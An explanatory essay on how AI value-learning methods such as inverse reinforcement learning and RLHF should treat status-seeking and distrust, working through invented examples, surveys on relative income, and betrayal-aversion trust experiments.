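# Should value learning treat distrust and positional concern as genuine values or as errors?

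## What a system that learns values must decide about status and suspicion

Value learning uses people's choices, ratings or words to infer what they want, so that an AI system can act on it. Designers turned to it because they can seldom write down in advance what a person wants. Most methods store those wants as a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number based on how much the person wants it. A short rule works for chess, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a comparable rule for scrambling an egg, an example that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on robots.

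Value learning methods have particular trouble with what people do for status and what they do out of suspicion. One person might turn down money to stay ahead of her colleagues, and another because a stranger is offering it. A system that learns from such people can treat their behavior as reflecting a value to serve, a mistake to correct, or a real wish that it still shouldn't help fulfill, and it will act differently in each case.

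### How a system learns what someone wants

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and finds, by trial and error, the behaviour that earns the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program receives the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with plain copying, using the example of an expert's routes through a city. A copying program learns which way the expert turns at each corner, while an inverse program tries to learn what the expert cares about, such as short distances or quiet streets, and can then plan a route the expert never drove. Google Maps applied the inverse method to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust believe this is the method's largest published use.

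Chatbots mostly learn from ratings, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the picked reply the higher score, and the chatbot then trains to earn high scores. The detour exists to save human labour, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, since the reward model can score far more replies than people could. (A rating is not quite a personal preference. Raters usually answer a narrower question, such as whether a reply is helpful or harmless, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out.)

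Both methods need some assumption about how wants turn into choices. The usual one is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, with random error. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of beta times its value:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfection, which is why *Human irrationality* (2021) calls β the rationality constant. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the common practice in work on human ratings is equivalent to setting β to 1. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that if all we know about people is that they do well enough on average, the Boltzmann formula adds the least further assumption about how they choose.

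There is less agreement about what the random part represents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats it as error, meaning a person's failure to get the most of what they truly want. Economists use nearly the same formula but, as Rawat and Rust explain, attribute the randomness to reasons that the person can see and the observer can't.

### Mara and Tomas

A hypothetical worker, Mara, has two job offers for the same work and hours. One pays 80,000 a year in a team where most people earn 95,000. The other pays 70,000 in a team where most earn 60,000, and she takes it. Her choice looks like positional concern, which means caring about how much one has compared with others, apart from the absolute amount.

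Suppose a system's reward function for Mara contains only her salary, counted in units of 10,000. The offers are worth 8 and 7, and with β at 1 the formula gives her about a 27 per cent chance of taking the lower-paid one. Doing so once could be a slip. But if she faces five such choices and takes the lower-paid offer every time, the chance of five slips is about one in 700. If the reward function also includes rank, and being ahead is worth 30,000 a year to her, the probability of the same five choices rises above one half. A system free to adjust the reward function will therefore conclude that Mara values being ahead. It will do so without anyone having judged that she does, because the formula assumes that all errors are random and her choices weren't.

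A stranger asks Tomas, another invented person, for 1,000 to buy goods and promises to pay him back 1,500 after selling them. In Tomas's town, nine in ten strangers would keep that promise and the tenth would disappear with the money. The deal therefore returns 1,350 on average, but Tomas refuses it. His refusal is an example of distrust, an unwillingness to rely on others that may come from a belief about them, a dislike of being betrayed, or habit.

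Tomas's refusal makes sense if he cares only about money and thinks that fewer than two strangers in three are honest. It also makes sense if he knows the true odds and betrayal feels as bad to him as losing a further 3,500 or more. Rawat and Rust explain why choices alone generally do not determine both what people want and what they believe, and how analysts get round this by assuming one of the two. Analysts can safely assume that a professional tennis player wants to win the game, so they can infer what the server believes about the odds from the direction of the serves. Analysts of economic choices may instead assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. That assumption would rule out, without any evidence about Tomas, the possibility that he is mistaken about strangers, so all of his suspicion would count as taste.

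### Five readings, five kinds of help

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug that most people know to be useless. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Each explanation implies something different about what the person wants. The case of Mara and Tomas has at least five possible explanations, and an AI assistant acting for them would have to do something different under each.

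The concern may be a value held for its own sake. In that case, Mara wants to be ahead even if it brings her nothing else, just as other people want to live by the sea, and Tomas minds betrayal itself, apart from the money. The assistant should then look for jobs where Mara will rank high and tell her how much salary she would give up for the rank. For Tomas, it should look for deals in which nobody can betray him, such as those where the other side pays first.

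Concern about status or distrust of others may be a means to something else. Mara wants security, and she thinks the best-paid people on a team are the last to be laid off. Tomas has rent due and can't risk 1,000 this month on anyone. Here the assistant should serve the end and can drop the means. A permanent post would suit Mara well even if she earned less than her colleagues, and Tomas could take a smaller share of the same deal. This reading is easy to miss. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A system that assumes the person likes boring work will predict their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time.

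The concern may instead rest on a belief, which can be true or false. Mara believes that better-paid colleagues would look down on her, and Tomas believes that half of all strangers cheat. The assistant should check these beliefs, tell them what it finds, and let them choose again. If half the strangers in Tomas's town do cheat, his refusal was correct.

A bias in planning is harder to help with, because the person already knows the facts. The fault is in the planner, the technical term for whatever turns a person's wants into actions. Mara saw the two teams' salaries side by side and could think of nothing else, though within a month she would have stopped noticing what anyone earned. Tomas lost his savings to a swindler at twenty and now says no before he has read the offer. More information won't help either of them much. The assistant might show Mara what each salary would buy, or persuade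 Tomas to wait until the next day to decide. It might also give these choices less weight when it learns what they want.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have built that last remedy for training on human ratings. A language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a bias, and β for that choice becomes logistic(k(θ − D)), where θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. A choice that looks biased gets a β near zero and has almost no effect on the reward model. The scheme needs a standard for what counts as a bias. The test questions come from collections of textbook errors, such as the gambler's fallacy, in which one answer counts as sound. Horter and colleagues left out examples of stereotyping because they classed these as social biases, not cognitive ones. Mara's choice of job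 has no agreed correct answer, and Tomas's has one only for the question of the odds.

Finally, the concern may be a genuine wish that should not count. Mara knows what she is doing and enjoys it when her colleagues have less. Tomas would trust this stranger, but he doesn't want the stranger's people to prosper. Neither of them is making an error. An assistant that declines to serve such wishes would compare Mara's offers on pay and work but not rank, and would present the stranger's proposal to Tomas as it would anyone else's. Both could still choose as they did before, but the assistant wouldn't help them act on these wishes.

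### Whose concern it is, and whether it counts

Asking whether a concern is a value or an error combines two questions. The first is whether the concern is really the person's own, that is, whether Mara would keep it if she knew the facts, had thought it over, and nobody were pressuring her. The second is whether it should influence what an assistant does.

Whether an attitude is a genuine value and whether a system should give it weight are separate questions. Mara's pleasure in her colleagues' lower pay may be entirely her own, but some economists and philosophers would still leave it out of the count, a move known as preference laundering. Tomas's view of strangers may be plainly false, but there is still a good case for respecting his refusal, since the 1,000 is his and he may keep it for bad reasons. A system that only rates attitudes on a scale from "value" to "error" can't represent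 either case.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes the preferences a person's behaviour suggests (revealed preferences) from those the person would have if rational and well informed (informed preferences). Following informed preferences instead of revealed ones, a popular remedy, would deal with Tomas's bad estimate but not with malice. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that a well-informed person who reasons soundly could still have any aim, including harming others, and concludes that an AI system may need further limits even when it follows informed preferences. Once a system has settled whether a concern is really the person's own, it must still decide whether to serve it.

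Whether a value is a person's own is not a plain matter of fact either. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same from outside whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. To filter out the pressure, somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which circumstances disqualify a choice, and the paper argues that these answers can't be read off a record of preferences. Suppose Mara's parents ranked their children aloud at dinner. Her concern with rank may be a pressure she never shook off, or it may by now be just what she is like. An impossibility theorem makes the difficulty precise by showing that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their errors.

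An assistant should ask people whether their distrust or concern for status reflects what they value. But few people admit to envy, and someone who refuses strangers out of habit can usually give a reason for it. The assistant therefore has to interpret their answers as evidence, just as it interprets their behavior.

Designers can't avoid this problem by modeling the person more accurately. A system that acted on a perfect model of Tomas would refuse every deal he refuses. To do better than he does, a system needs an error model, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls "the main affair." This is an account of which parts of Tomas's conduct are mistakes, and it determines what the system keeps and what it throws away.

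### Why the two concerns belong together

Positional concern and distrust raise much the same difficulty for a system that learns values, even though they seem to have little in common. Mara cares about her colleagues' position, while Tomas mostly wants to be left alone.

Concerns about status and suspicion both involve other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize most alignment methods for treating preferences as "asocial", as if what a person wants didn't depend on what others have, want or expect. A reward function that includes only Mara's own salary, hours and commute omits the other person's pay, which is what moved her. One that includes only Tomas's money assigns the same value to losing it to a thief as to losing it in a flood.

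Distrust and concern about status can be sensible responses to circumstances. When the best flats and school places go to the highest bidders, people's access to them depends on their relative income. Where no court will enforce a contract, it is prudent to avoid dealing with strangers. It is therefore risky to classify either concern as a bias just because it led someone to give up money in one observed choice. Classifying it as a value is also risky, because the concern might fade if the circumstances changed. Gabriel raises a related worry about adaptive preferences, such as those of people who have had so few opportunities that they no longer ask for much. An assistant that takes these preferences at face value prolongs the deprivation that shaped them.

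Serving either concern also affects people who never asked for the assistant's help. Mara may wish nobody ill, but she can only be ahead if someone else is behind, so an assistant with a million users like her can't put them all ahead. Tomas's refusal to deal with strangers deprives an honest stranger of a living. It also harms Tomas, because he never finds out how many strangers would have paid, and so his estimate doesn't change. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe the same loop in whole societies. Low trust can be rational for each person when institutions reward cheating and favouritism, and once people have absorbed it, it helps to keep those institutions going. They fear that an AI system trained to match local preferences would support this arrangement with fluent advice and ready-made justifications.

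That is a reason to doubt that an assistant should just serve these concerns, but a weaker reason to talk Mara and Tomas out of them. If Mara alone stops caring about rank, she loses the flat to someone who still cares. If Tomas alone starts trusting strangers in a town where they cheat, he loses 1,000 without making the town more honest.

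## A survey in which people chose to be poorer but ahead of others

For *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) gave a twelve-question survey to 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. One question posed a starker version of Mara's choice, between two worlds with identical prices. In World A, you earn $50,000 a year and others earn $25,000, while in World B, you earn $100,000 and others earn $200,000. Moving from A to B doubles what you can buy but takes you from twice everyone else's income to half of it. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mansion on the Wrong Side of Town*, 48 per cent chose World A.

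Other questions asked about things besides income. Respondents cared most about being ahead in attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor. They cared least about being ahead in vacation time, where 85 per cent chose the larger number of weeks. They chose rank more often for their children than for themselves, and students chose it more often than staff or faculty did. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reports that few respondents cared about rank in the two questions about things nobody wants.

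### How much rank has to matter

Suppose that a person's utility, the number a reward function gives to an outcome, is

U = ln(own income) − g × ln(others' income)

The logarithms make every doubling of income count equally, and g is the weight on what others earn. At g = 0 other people's income is irrelevant. At g = 1 only the ratio matters, so a pay rise that everyone gets in the same proportion does nobody any good. World A beats World B when

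ln 50 − g × ln 25 > ln 100 − g × ln 200

which rearranges to g × ln 8 > ln 2. Since ln 8 is three times ln 2, anyone who picks World A must have a g above 1/3. (Mara's choice of job needs a g above about 0.29.) A single answer only places a person above or below that line. Someone with a g of 0.3 and someone with a g of zero both pick World B.

If a learner's reward function contains only the person's own income, World B scores higher by ln 2, and the Boltzmann formula gives a person a 1/(1 + 2^β) chance of picking World A by mistake. With β at 1, a third of people would make this mistake. To produce 48 per cent, β has to fall to about 0.12, which makes the choice nearly random. The learner would then infer that public health researchers want money but are very bad at choosing the option that gives them more of it.

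The vacation answers count against this account. Respondents chose between one week off while others had none and two weeks while others had four, so the second option again doubled their own amount. *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) reports that only 20 per cent took the first option (15 per cent or fewer by the magazine's figure). A 20 per cent share implies a β of 2, so the same people on the same form would have to choose almost at random about salaries and quite carefully about vacation. To keep a single β, the learner would have to assume that doubling their vacation matters to them about seventeen times as much as doubling their pay. Random error is therefore a poor explanation, though a systematic mistake about the income question is still possible.

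### Later surveys

Alpizar and colleagues asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to choose repeatedly between two societies, which let them narrow each student's g to a range. The students were asked to choose on behalf of an imaginary grandchild so that their own circumstances wouldn't influence their choices. The average g for income was 0.45, but most students were far from it, with 44 per cent below 0.1 and 31 per cent above 1. The researchers suspect that some students took a short cut by always picking the higher income or always picking the higher rank, and that others were protecting an image of themselves as people who do or don't care about status.

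The differences between goods have held up well. In Costa Rica the median g was between 0.5 and 0.75 for cars and housing, and below 0.25 for insurance and vacation. In a 2007 paper using a random sample of Swedes, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson found, as *Mea Culpa* quotes them, that income and cars were highly positional on average, while leisure and car safety were not.

*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports the largest survey in the original format, conducted in Germany in December 2022. The 1,552 respondents could choose 3,000 euros a month while others get 2,000, or 4,000 while others get 6,000. Choosing the lower income requires a g above only about 0.26, a lower threshold than in the Harvard question. If Germans felt as the Harvard respondents did, at least 48 per cent should have chosen it, but just under 33 per cent did. Some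 of the gap may arise because the Germans could answer that they had no preference, and some because the Harvard sample included the students who were so keen on rank. Children's IQ was the only item on which more Germans chose rank than chose the larger amount.

Two studies with larger samples and repeated choices find weaker positional concern. *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK* (Shigeoka and Yamada, 2016) puts the average g at 0.13 in Britain and −0.06 in the United States, where people on average slightly preferred others to earn more. An earlier Japanese study co-written by Yamada found 0.46, but it told respondents to compare themselves with the average Japanese person, whereas the British and American respondents chose their own comparison group. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) finds that Americans would give up 0.164 per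 cent of their own income to lower the average income around them by 1 per cent.

| Survey | Respondents | Weight on others' income (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Solnick and Hemenway | 257 at Harvard | 48% above 0.33 |
| Alpizar and colleagues | 325 students, Costa Rica | average 0.45 |
| Behringer and colleagues | 1,552 in Germany | 33% above 0.26 |
| Shigeoka and Yamada | about 4,500 in the UK | average 0.13 |
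| Shigeoka and Yamada | about 4,500 in the US | average −0.06 |
| Bottan and colleagues | about 1,000 in the US | average 0.16 |

The American figure of 0.16 amounts to paying to make other people poorer, though this may be less bad than it sounds. The choices were hypothetical, and while about 59 per cent of participants preferred their peers to earn less, the other 41 per cent would have given up some income so that their peers could earn more. Bottan and colleagues think people weigh their own standing against the parks, schools and other shared benefits that richer neighbours bring.

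### What people want from being ahead

World A also appeals to people who have no wish to be ahead. In World B you earn $100,000 less than everyone else. If each dollar of that gap bothers you as much as losing 51 cents of your own, World B is worth less to you than World A's $50,000, and you pick World A without taking any pleasure in others' lower pay. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that his five-year-old son got three gifts at a friend's party while the friend got five, and that his son would have preferred they each get one. Hemenway attributed this to fairness.

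Shigeoka and Yamada tried a model with separate terms for being behind and being ahead. People in both countries disliked both, and disliked being ahead more. The researchers had not designed their questions for that model, so the estimate is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with a general desire to outrank people. The distinction matters in practice because someone who only hates being behind would be happy in a team where everyone earns the same, and an assistant could find such a team for any number of users at once.

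Rank may also be a means to other things. The survey specified identical prices to rule out the most obvious way in which other people's money affects what yours will buy, but this doesn't rule out every form of competition. Looks, intelligence and income all help people beat rivals to jobs and partners, whereas a neighbour's four weeks of vacation don't shorten your two. The Harvard answers roughly fit this pattern, and Hemenway drew the same contrast between things that are useful for getting other things and things that are pleasant in themselves.

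The best evidence comes from Bottan and colleagues, who added a third item to each scenario: what other people believe you earn. This let them separate the satisfaction of being richer than others from the benefit of seeming richer. Participants would give up 0.259 per cent of their true income to raise their apparent income by 1 per cent. Once the researchers accounted for this, the private satisfaction of being richer was too small to detect. At the upper end of the 90 per cent confidence interval, it was worth 19.3 per cent as much as looking richer. Any wish to outrank others even if nobody knew is therefore probably weak. The result doesn't settle whether people want admiration for its own sake or for the better treatment it brings.

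Other people's income can also be informative. Akay and Martinsson (2012), in *Positional Concerns through the Life Cycle*, followed Germans from 1984 to 2009 and found that the incomes of comparable people did little harm to the life satisfaction of the young, and sometimes went with higher satisfaction. Their explanation is that a 25-year-old takes well-paid peers as a sign of their own future income. Positional concern grew with age, so a system that learned a user's g at 25 and never checked again would have an outdated value by the time the user was 50.

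### Did they misunderstand the question?

Respondents may have missed the instruction about prices. Bottan and colleagues tested for this with three questions, one of which asked whether houses cost more in the scenarios where average income is higher. Under the experiment's rules, they don't. Only 69 per cent of participants got at least two questions right at the first attempt. The researchers explained each wrong answer before the choices began, and leaving out people who had failed an attention check did not change the results much. The same confusion may well have affected some answers in the older surveys.

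How the question is asked matters even more. In the main version of their experiment, Bottan and colleagues asked participants which option most others would choose and paid $2 for accurate guesses, on the assumption that people guess by consulting their own wishes. When they instead asked participants what they would choose themselves, and paid nothing for accuracy, the result for apparent income changed sign, and people on average preferred to seem poorer than they were. The researchers attribute the reversal to a taboo on vanity. A system would infer from the direct answers that its users want to hide their money, and from the guesses that they want to show it.

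An undergraduate thesis, *Positionality of Income* (Keshwani, 2013), provides some direct evidence that positional concern is an error. Keshwani found, as an earlier study had, that people who chose the higher absolute income tended to score better on a measure of cognition. But Keshwani predicted this because standard economic theory treats the higher absolute income as the rational choice, which is the point in dispute. High scorers may have read the question more carefully, and may also have been better at spotting the answer an examiner would want.

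The German survey is evidence against this. Behringer and colleagues also asked people how often they compare themselves with others. Those who said they compare a lot were more likely to choose rank for every item except debt. For income, the link remained after the researchers controlled for people's satisfaction with their income and leisure, their belief in hard work, and their views on what economic growth does to the environment. If people chose rank because they misread the question, we wouldn't expect their choices to correlate with how they describe themselves elsewhere in the questionnaire. There was also a hint that people unhappy with their income were more likely to take the larger sum. If so, the survey slightly understates how much people care about rank.

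### Telling people that comparison makes them unhappy

If positional choices rest on a mistake, correcting the mistake should change them. Shigeoka and Yamada came close to testing this in a 2014 experiment with about 4,500 people in each country. Each person made six choices between pairs of incomes, read a short text, then made six more. One group saw a chart of the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average happiness has stayed flat in some countries while incomes rose. A second group saw the same chart with two added sentences, which explained that researchers attribute the pattern to people comparing incomes, and that as long as they do, "increasing everyone's income increases the happiness of no one." A control group read about Arctic sea ice.

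The chart alone had no effect in either country. With the two extra sentences, Americans still didn't change, but the British came to care slightly more about other people's income. Their average g rose by 0.012 from 0.127, or about a tenth, which was only just statistically significant at the loosest conventional level. Among the British who had previously cared less than the median about others' incomes, g rose by 0.020, compared with 0.004 among the rest, though this difference could be due to chance.

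This counts against one simple version of the error reading. If people chose rank only because they hadn't noticed what comparison does to them, the message should have lowered g, and it didn't in either country. But it isn't clear that the message corrected anything. Anyone who believed it learned that happiness depends on relative income, which is a good reason to pay more attention to relative income. The British respondents who had cared least about others' pay had the most to learn from this, and their answers seem to have changed the most.

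Shigeoka and Yamada prefer another explanation. They think the text drew attention to comparison and, by mentioning that everyone does it, gave people moral licence to do it too. If anything, that would support the error reading. A weight on comparison that rises because somebody has just mentioned other people's salaries looks more like a bias in planning than something a person values, and nobody would expect information to correct such a bias. On either account, a learner would have recorded slightly different values for these people if it had measured them after the second text rather than before it.

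The American result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average American in the sample had no positional concern for the message to remove. But the researchers also looked separately at Americans with more and less positional concern, and found no effect in either half. They couldn't check whether the British shift lasted beyond the survey. They also didn't try a blunter message, such as telling people to stop comparing, which they suggest might work better.

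### Real moves, real cities

Sceptics think this evidence relies too much on questionnaires. Greene and Nelson (2007), in *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, ran extensive surveys and found that the answers depended on how the survey was designed and how much respondents knew. They argue that people's actual choices show an interest in real income. The economist Bryan Caplan (2025), in *People Barely Care About Relative Income*, argues that anyone can become relatively rich by moving to a poorer neighbourhood, state or country, but hardly anyone does so for that reason. He concludes that people barely care about relative income.

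Caplan's observation refutes the view that people care only about rank, but it is weaker evidence against a modest g. Moving somewhere poorer usually means giving up income, friends and decent schools, and someone can care about rank and still care more about those. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay was reposted, added that people don't change their comparison group when they move. One wrote that an American in Manila still compares himself with Americans, and that a student who leaves an elite university for a weaker one ranks higher in the class but lower in the wider world.

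A fairer test needs people who must move anyway and would earn about the same wherever they went. Newly qualified American doctors are in that position when they rank hospital training programmes, which pay almost identical salaries in cities that differ greatly in how rich everyone else is. *Choosing Your Pond* (Bottan and Perez-Truglia, 2017) surveyed 1,080 medical students about their two favourite programmes shortly before the deadline for submitting rankings. On average, the students preferred the city where their earnings would rank higher. They would accept a cost of living 0.925 percentage points higher for each percentage point they gained in the local earnings ranking. To test whether rank itself affected their choices, the researchers also gave students official estimates of their rank in each city, choosing at random between two data sources that disagreed. The results of this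 experiment were less precise but in the same direction.

Prestige and career prospects mattered much more to the students than rank did. The average also hides a reversal, since students with partners preferred to be poorer but ahead of others, while single students preferred the richer city. The researchers favour the explanation that single people expect better dating and public services there. Because the reward function has no term for finding a partner, a system that learned from a student's choice while single would get the sign of g wrong a few years later, once that student had a partner.

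The broadest study partly supports the sceptics but also weakens Caplan's test. Kudrna (2023), in *Reference Groups and Relative Effects on Well-Being*, built more than 300 measures of people's standing relative to some group and compared them with the well-being of over 30,000 adults in the United States and England. Measures based on geography alone, such as the average income in a person's state, showed no consistent link. In the American data, only comparisons with people of a similar age in the same state were statistically significant. In the English data, which covered only people over 50, many more measures were significant, most reliably a person's rank in wealth and their own sense of where they stood in society. If people compare themselves with their age group and hardly at all with their neighbours, they would gain little by moving to a poor neighbourhood, so their staying put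 is weak evidence about whether they care about relative position.

As Kudrna acknowledges, none of this shows that low rank causes unhappiness. If it does, the results suggest that it mainly affects how people judge their lives as a whole, since nearly all the links were with those judgments. In the English data, only three measures were linked to how people had felt during the past week, and all three were people's own impressions of their standing.

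### What a wrong reading would cost Mara

The view that positional choices are simply errors fits this evidence worst. People's choices vary sensibly between goods and agree with what they say about themselves, and doctors make similar choices when deciding where to live. But the evidence shows little sign of a strong wish to be ahead for its own sake. Most of what the surveys measure looks like a moderate concern with how one appears to others and the consequences of that, and the strength of this concern varies enormously from person to person.

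Suppose Mara's g is 0.45 and her assistant assumes it is zero. It steers her to the job paying 80,000 among better-paid colleagues, which for her is as bad as a 7 per cent pay cut. The opposite mistake is worse. If her g is zero and the assistant assumes it is 0.45, she takes the other job and loses 10,000 a year for a rank she doesn't care about. An assistant that applied the Costa Rican average to everyone would still make this second mistake, because it would recommend the lower-paid job to all of those students, including the 44 per cent for whom other people's pay hardly matters.

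Even an accurate g would leave out why Mara cares about being ahead of others, which the assistant needs to know. If she cares how she looks to them, a more impressive job title at the better-paying firm might satisfy her without reducing her pay. So the assistant should ask her who will know what she earns.

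## A trust experiment that separates fear of betrayal from fear of loss

Tomas may have refused to lend to a stranger because he expected to lose the money, or because he would hate to lose it through betrayal. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) devised an experiment that measures how much people mind betrayal without having to measure how honest they think others are.

### Ten dollars for certain, or a risk

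The experiment used a version of the trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then repay the trust or exploit it. The first player can take a safe option that gives both players $10. Otherwise, the partner chooses between $15 each and a split that gives the partner $22 and the first player $8. The two are strangers who play once, identified by code numbers, so a partner who takes the $22 need not fear revenge or a bad reputation.

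Another group faced the same payoffs, but a random draw replaced the partner's decision. These players still had a partner, who received $10, $15 or $22 depending on the draw. Keeping the partner matters because some people dislike getting $8 when someone else gets $22, whatever the cause. That dislike should affect both games equally, so any difference in the results should come from having a person decide. A third group took the same gamble with no partner. The 145 participants were all students, and each played only one of the games.

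Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each player for a minimum acceptable probability, the lowest chance of getting the $15 at which the player would give up the safe $10. The answers didn't affect the true chance, which in the trust game was the share of partners in the session who had chosen the equal split. In the other two games it was 29 per cent, a figure kept in a sealed envelope on the blackboard. Players took the risk if their minimum was no higher than the true chance. Otherwise they got the $10.

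A player does best under these rules by answering honestly. Suppose she would accept any chance of 0.4 or better. If she says 0.6 and the true chance is 0.5, she gets $10 when she would rather have taken the risk. If she says 0.2 and the true chance is 0.3, she ends up with a risk she likes less than the $10. Saying 0.4 is the only way to be sure of avoiding both mistakes. She can't improve the odds by asking for better ones. Every player had to pass a quiz on these rules before the game began.

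### Turning a threshold into dollars

Someone who cares only about their own expected money is indifferent between the two options when

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10

which gives p = 2/7, or about 0.29. In the random-draw game with a partner, the average threshold was 0.32 and the median 0.29, so the typical player came close to this benchmark. People who gambled alone asked for 0.37 on average, which was not significantly different. When a person decided, the average rose to 0.54 and the median to 0.5, and the most common answer was 0.75.

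Now suppose that betrayal hurts as much as losing a further b dollars. The bad outcome is then worth 8 − b when a person causes it, and the threshold becomes

p = (2 + b)/(7 + b)

A threshold of 0.5 implies a b of $3, which is more than the $2 that the betrayed player actually loses. A threshold of 0.75 implies $13. The formula assumes that the player is neutral about risk, and most people aren't. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) therefore use a more general form, (s + b)/(1 + b), where s is the threshold for a random draw and b is a fraction of the difference in worth between the good and bad outcomes. Putting the two averages, 0.32 and 0.54, into this version gives a b of about 0.48, or roughly $3.35 of the $7 difference. (Strictly, b is a net figure. If repaid trust feels better than a lucky draw, betrayal must hurt even more than this to produce the same threshold.)

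With Tomas's stakes, the formula is (1,000 + b)/(1,500 + b). For the median student, betrayal hurt one and a half times as much as the lost money. If the same were true of Tomas, b would be 1,500 and he would lend whenever at least 83 per cent of strangers were honest. In his town 90 per cent are, yet he refuses, so either he minds betrayal a good deal more than the median student did, or he probably underestimates how honest strangers are. Scaling up from a loss of $2 to a loss of 1,000 is speculative, but if the hurt grows more slowly than the money, it explains even less of his refusal.

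This part of distrust looks like a value because a belief about strangers shouldn't affect it. A player who expects one partner in ten to be honest and a player who expects nine in ten should both say 0.5 if they feel the same about the outcomes, even though the pessimist expects to go home with $10. Tomas may have learned his estimate of strangers from a swindler or inherited it from his grandparents. Better statistics could change that estimate, but not the odds he needs. Programs that try to infer beliefs and values together from ordinary choices don't get this separation. The method still doesn't rule out a bias in planning, because a player might dread betrayal while filling in the form and get over it within the hour.

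### Six countries

Bohnet and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, and added the earlier American results, for a total of 833 students. They scaled the payoffs to a student research assistant's hourly wage in each country.

| Country | Average threshold, person decides | Average threshold, random draw | Gap | Partners who chose the equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
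| Oman | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 32% |
| United States | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 29% |
| Turkey | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 46% |
| Switzerland | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 28% |
| China | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 29% |
| Brazil | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 35% |
| All six | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | |

The gap was positive in every country but statistically significant in only four. In Brazil and China it could be due to chance, and in Switzerland it was significant only at the loosest conventional level in the simplest test. The samples were small, with 21 to 49 first players in each country's trust game.

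Surveys regularly put Brazil's level of trust among the lowest in the world, yet its students had the smallest gap. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that Brazilians may distrust others because they expect them to be untrustworthy, which would make their distrust mostly a belief. A value-learning system with data only on refusals to trust might treat a Brazilian and an Omani user alike, even though the Brazilian needs reliable information about who is honest and the Omani needs protection against betrayal. The Brazilian partners were about as honest as partners elsewhere, so any Brazilian student who expected much worse was mistaken, at least about fellow students.

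In every country, the average first player asked for better odds than the partners offered. At the American rate of honesty, the risk was worth $10.03 on average, so refusing it for the safe $10 cost a player about three cents. In Turkey, where 46 per cent of partners were honest, the risk was worth 11.22 points, compared with a safe 10.

### Is it really betrayal?

A rival explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. What counts as a loss depends on a person's reference point. Suppose losses count double, and a player thinks of the safe $10 as already hers. She sees the $8 as a loss of $2 and the $15 as a gain of $5, so her threshold solves 5p = 2 × 2(1 − p), which gives 0.44. If her reference point is $8 instead, nothing is a loss and her threshold is 0.29. With the same $10 reference point in both games, loss aversion would raise both thresholds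 equally. But if facing a person makes players protective of their $10 and facing an urn doesn't, loss aversion could produce a gap of about 0.16, as large as the six-country average, without anyone minding betrayal.

Players may also dislike giving up control to another person, whatever that person intends. Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered this and pointed to other experiments, in which employers pay to punish workers who answer a high wage with little effort. A dislike of losing control wouldn't explain that. An experiment by Butler and Miller, described in Polipciuc's *Group identity and betrayal* (2022), provides more direct evidence. Their players faced partners who didn't know what their own choices would lead to, so they couldn't intend to betray anyone. The gap vanished or reversed, although these partners had just as much control.

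The threshold question keeps players' beliefs about their odds from affecting their answers only if they reason as expected utility theory assumes, and people often don't. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* reports that people state lower thresholds when their prospects are worse. It is hard to know whether this widens or narrows the gap. Players who suspected the experimenters of putting a stingy number in the envelope would state lower thresholds for the random draw, which would exaggerate betrayal aversion. Players who expected worse odds from their partners than from the envelope would lower their thresholds more for partners, which would hide some of it. *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion* (2020) notes that people may react differently to unknown odds when the uncertainty is about other people, and finds that this, rather than betrayal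 aversion, can explain the results of its own experiment.

Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, avoided the problem of loss aversion by having human partners make the decisions in both versions of the game. *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011) gives the details. An investor either splits $10 evenly with a partner or lets the money triple to $30. The partner then either splits the $30 evenly or keeps $28 and leaves the investor $2. In the ordinary version, 65.4 per cent of investors trusted their partners and let the money triple. In the other version, a computer paid each investor according to a random draw from all the partners' choices. An investor who got $2 knew that some partner had been selfish but never found out what their own partner had done. The payoffs and the true odds were the same as in the ordinary version, but 92 per cent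 of investors took the risk. When a third group could choose between the two kinds of payment, every investor took the risk.

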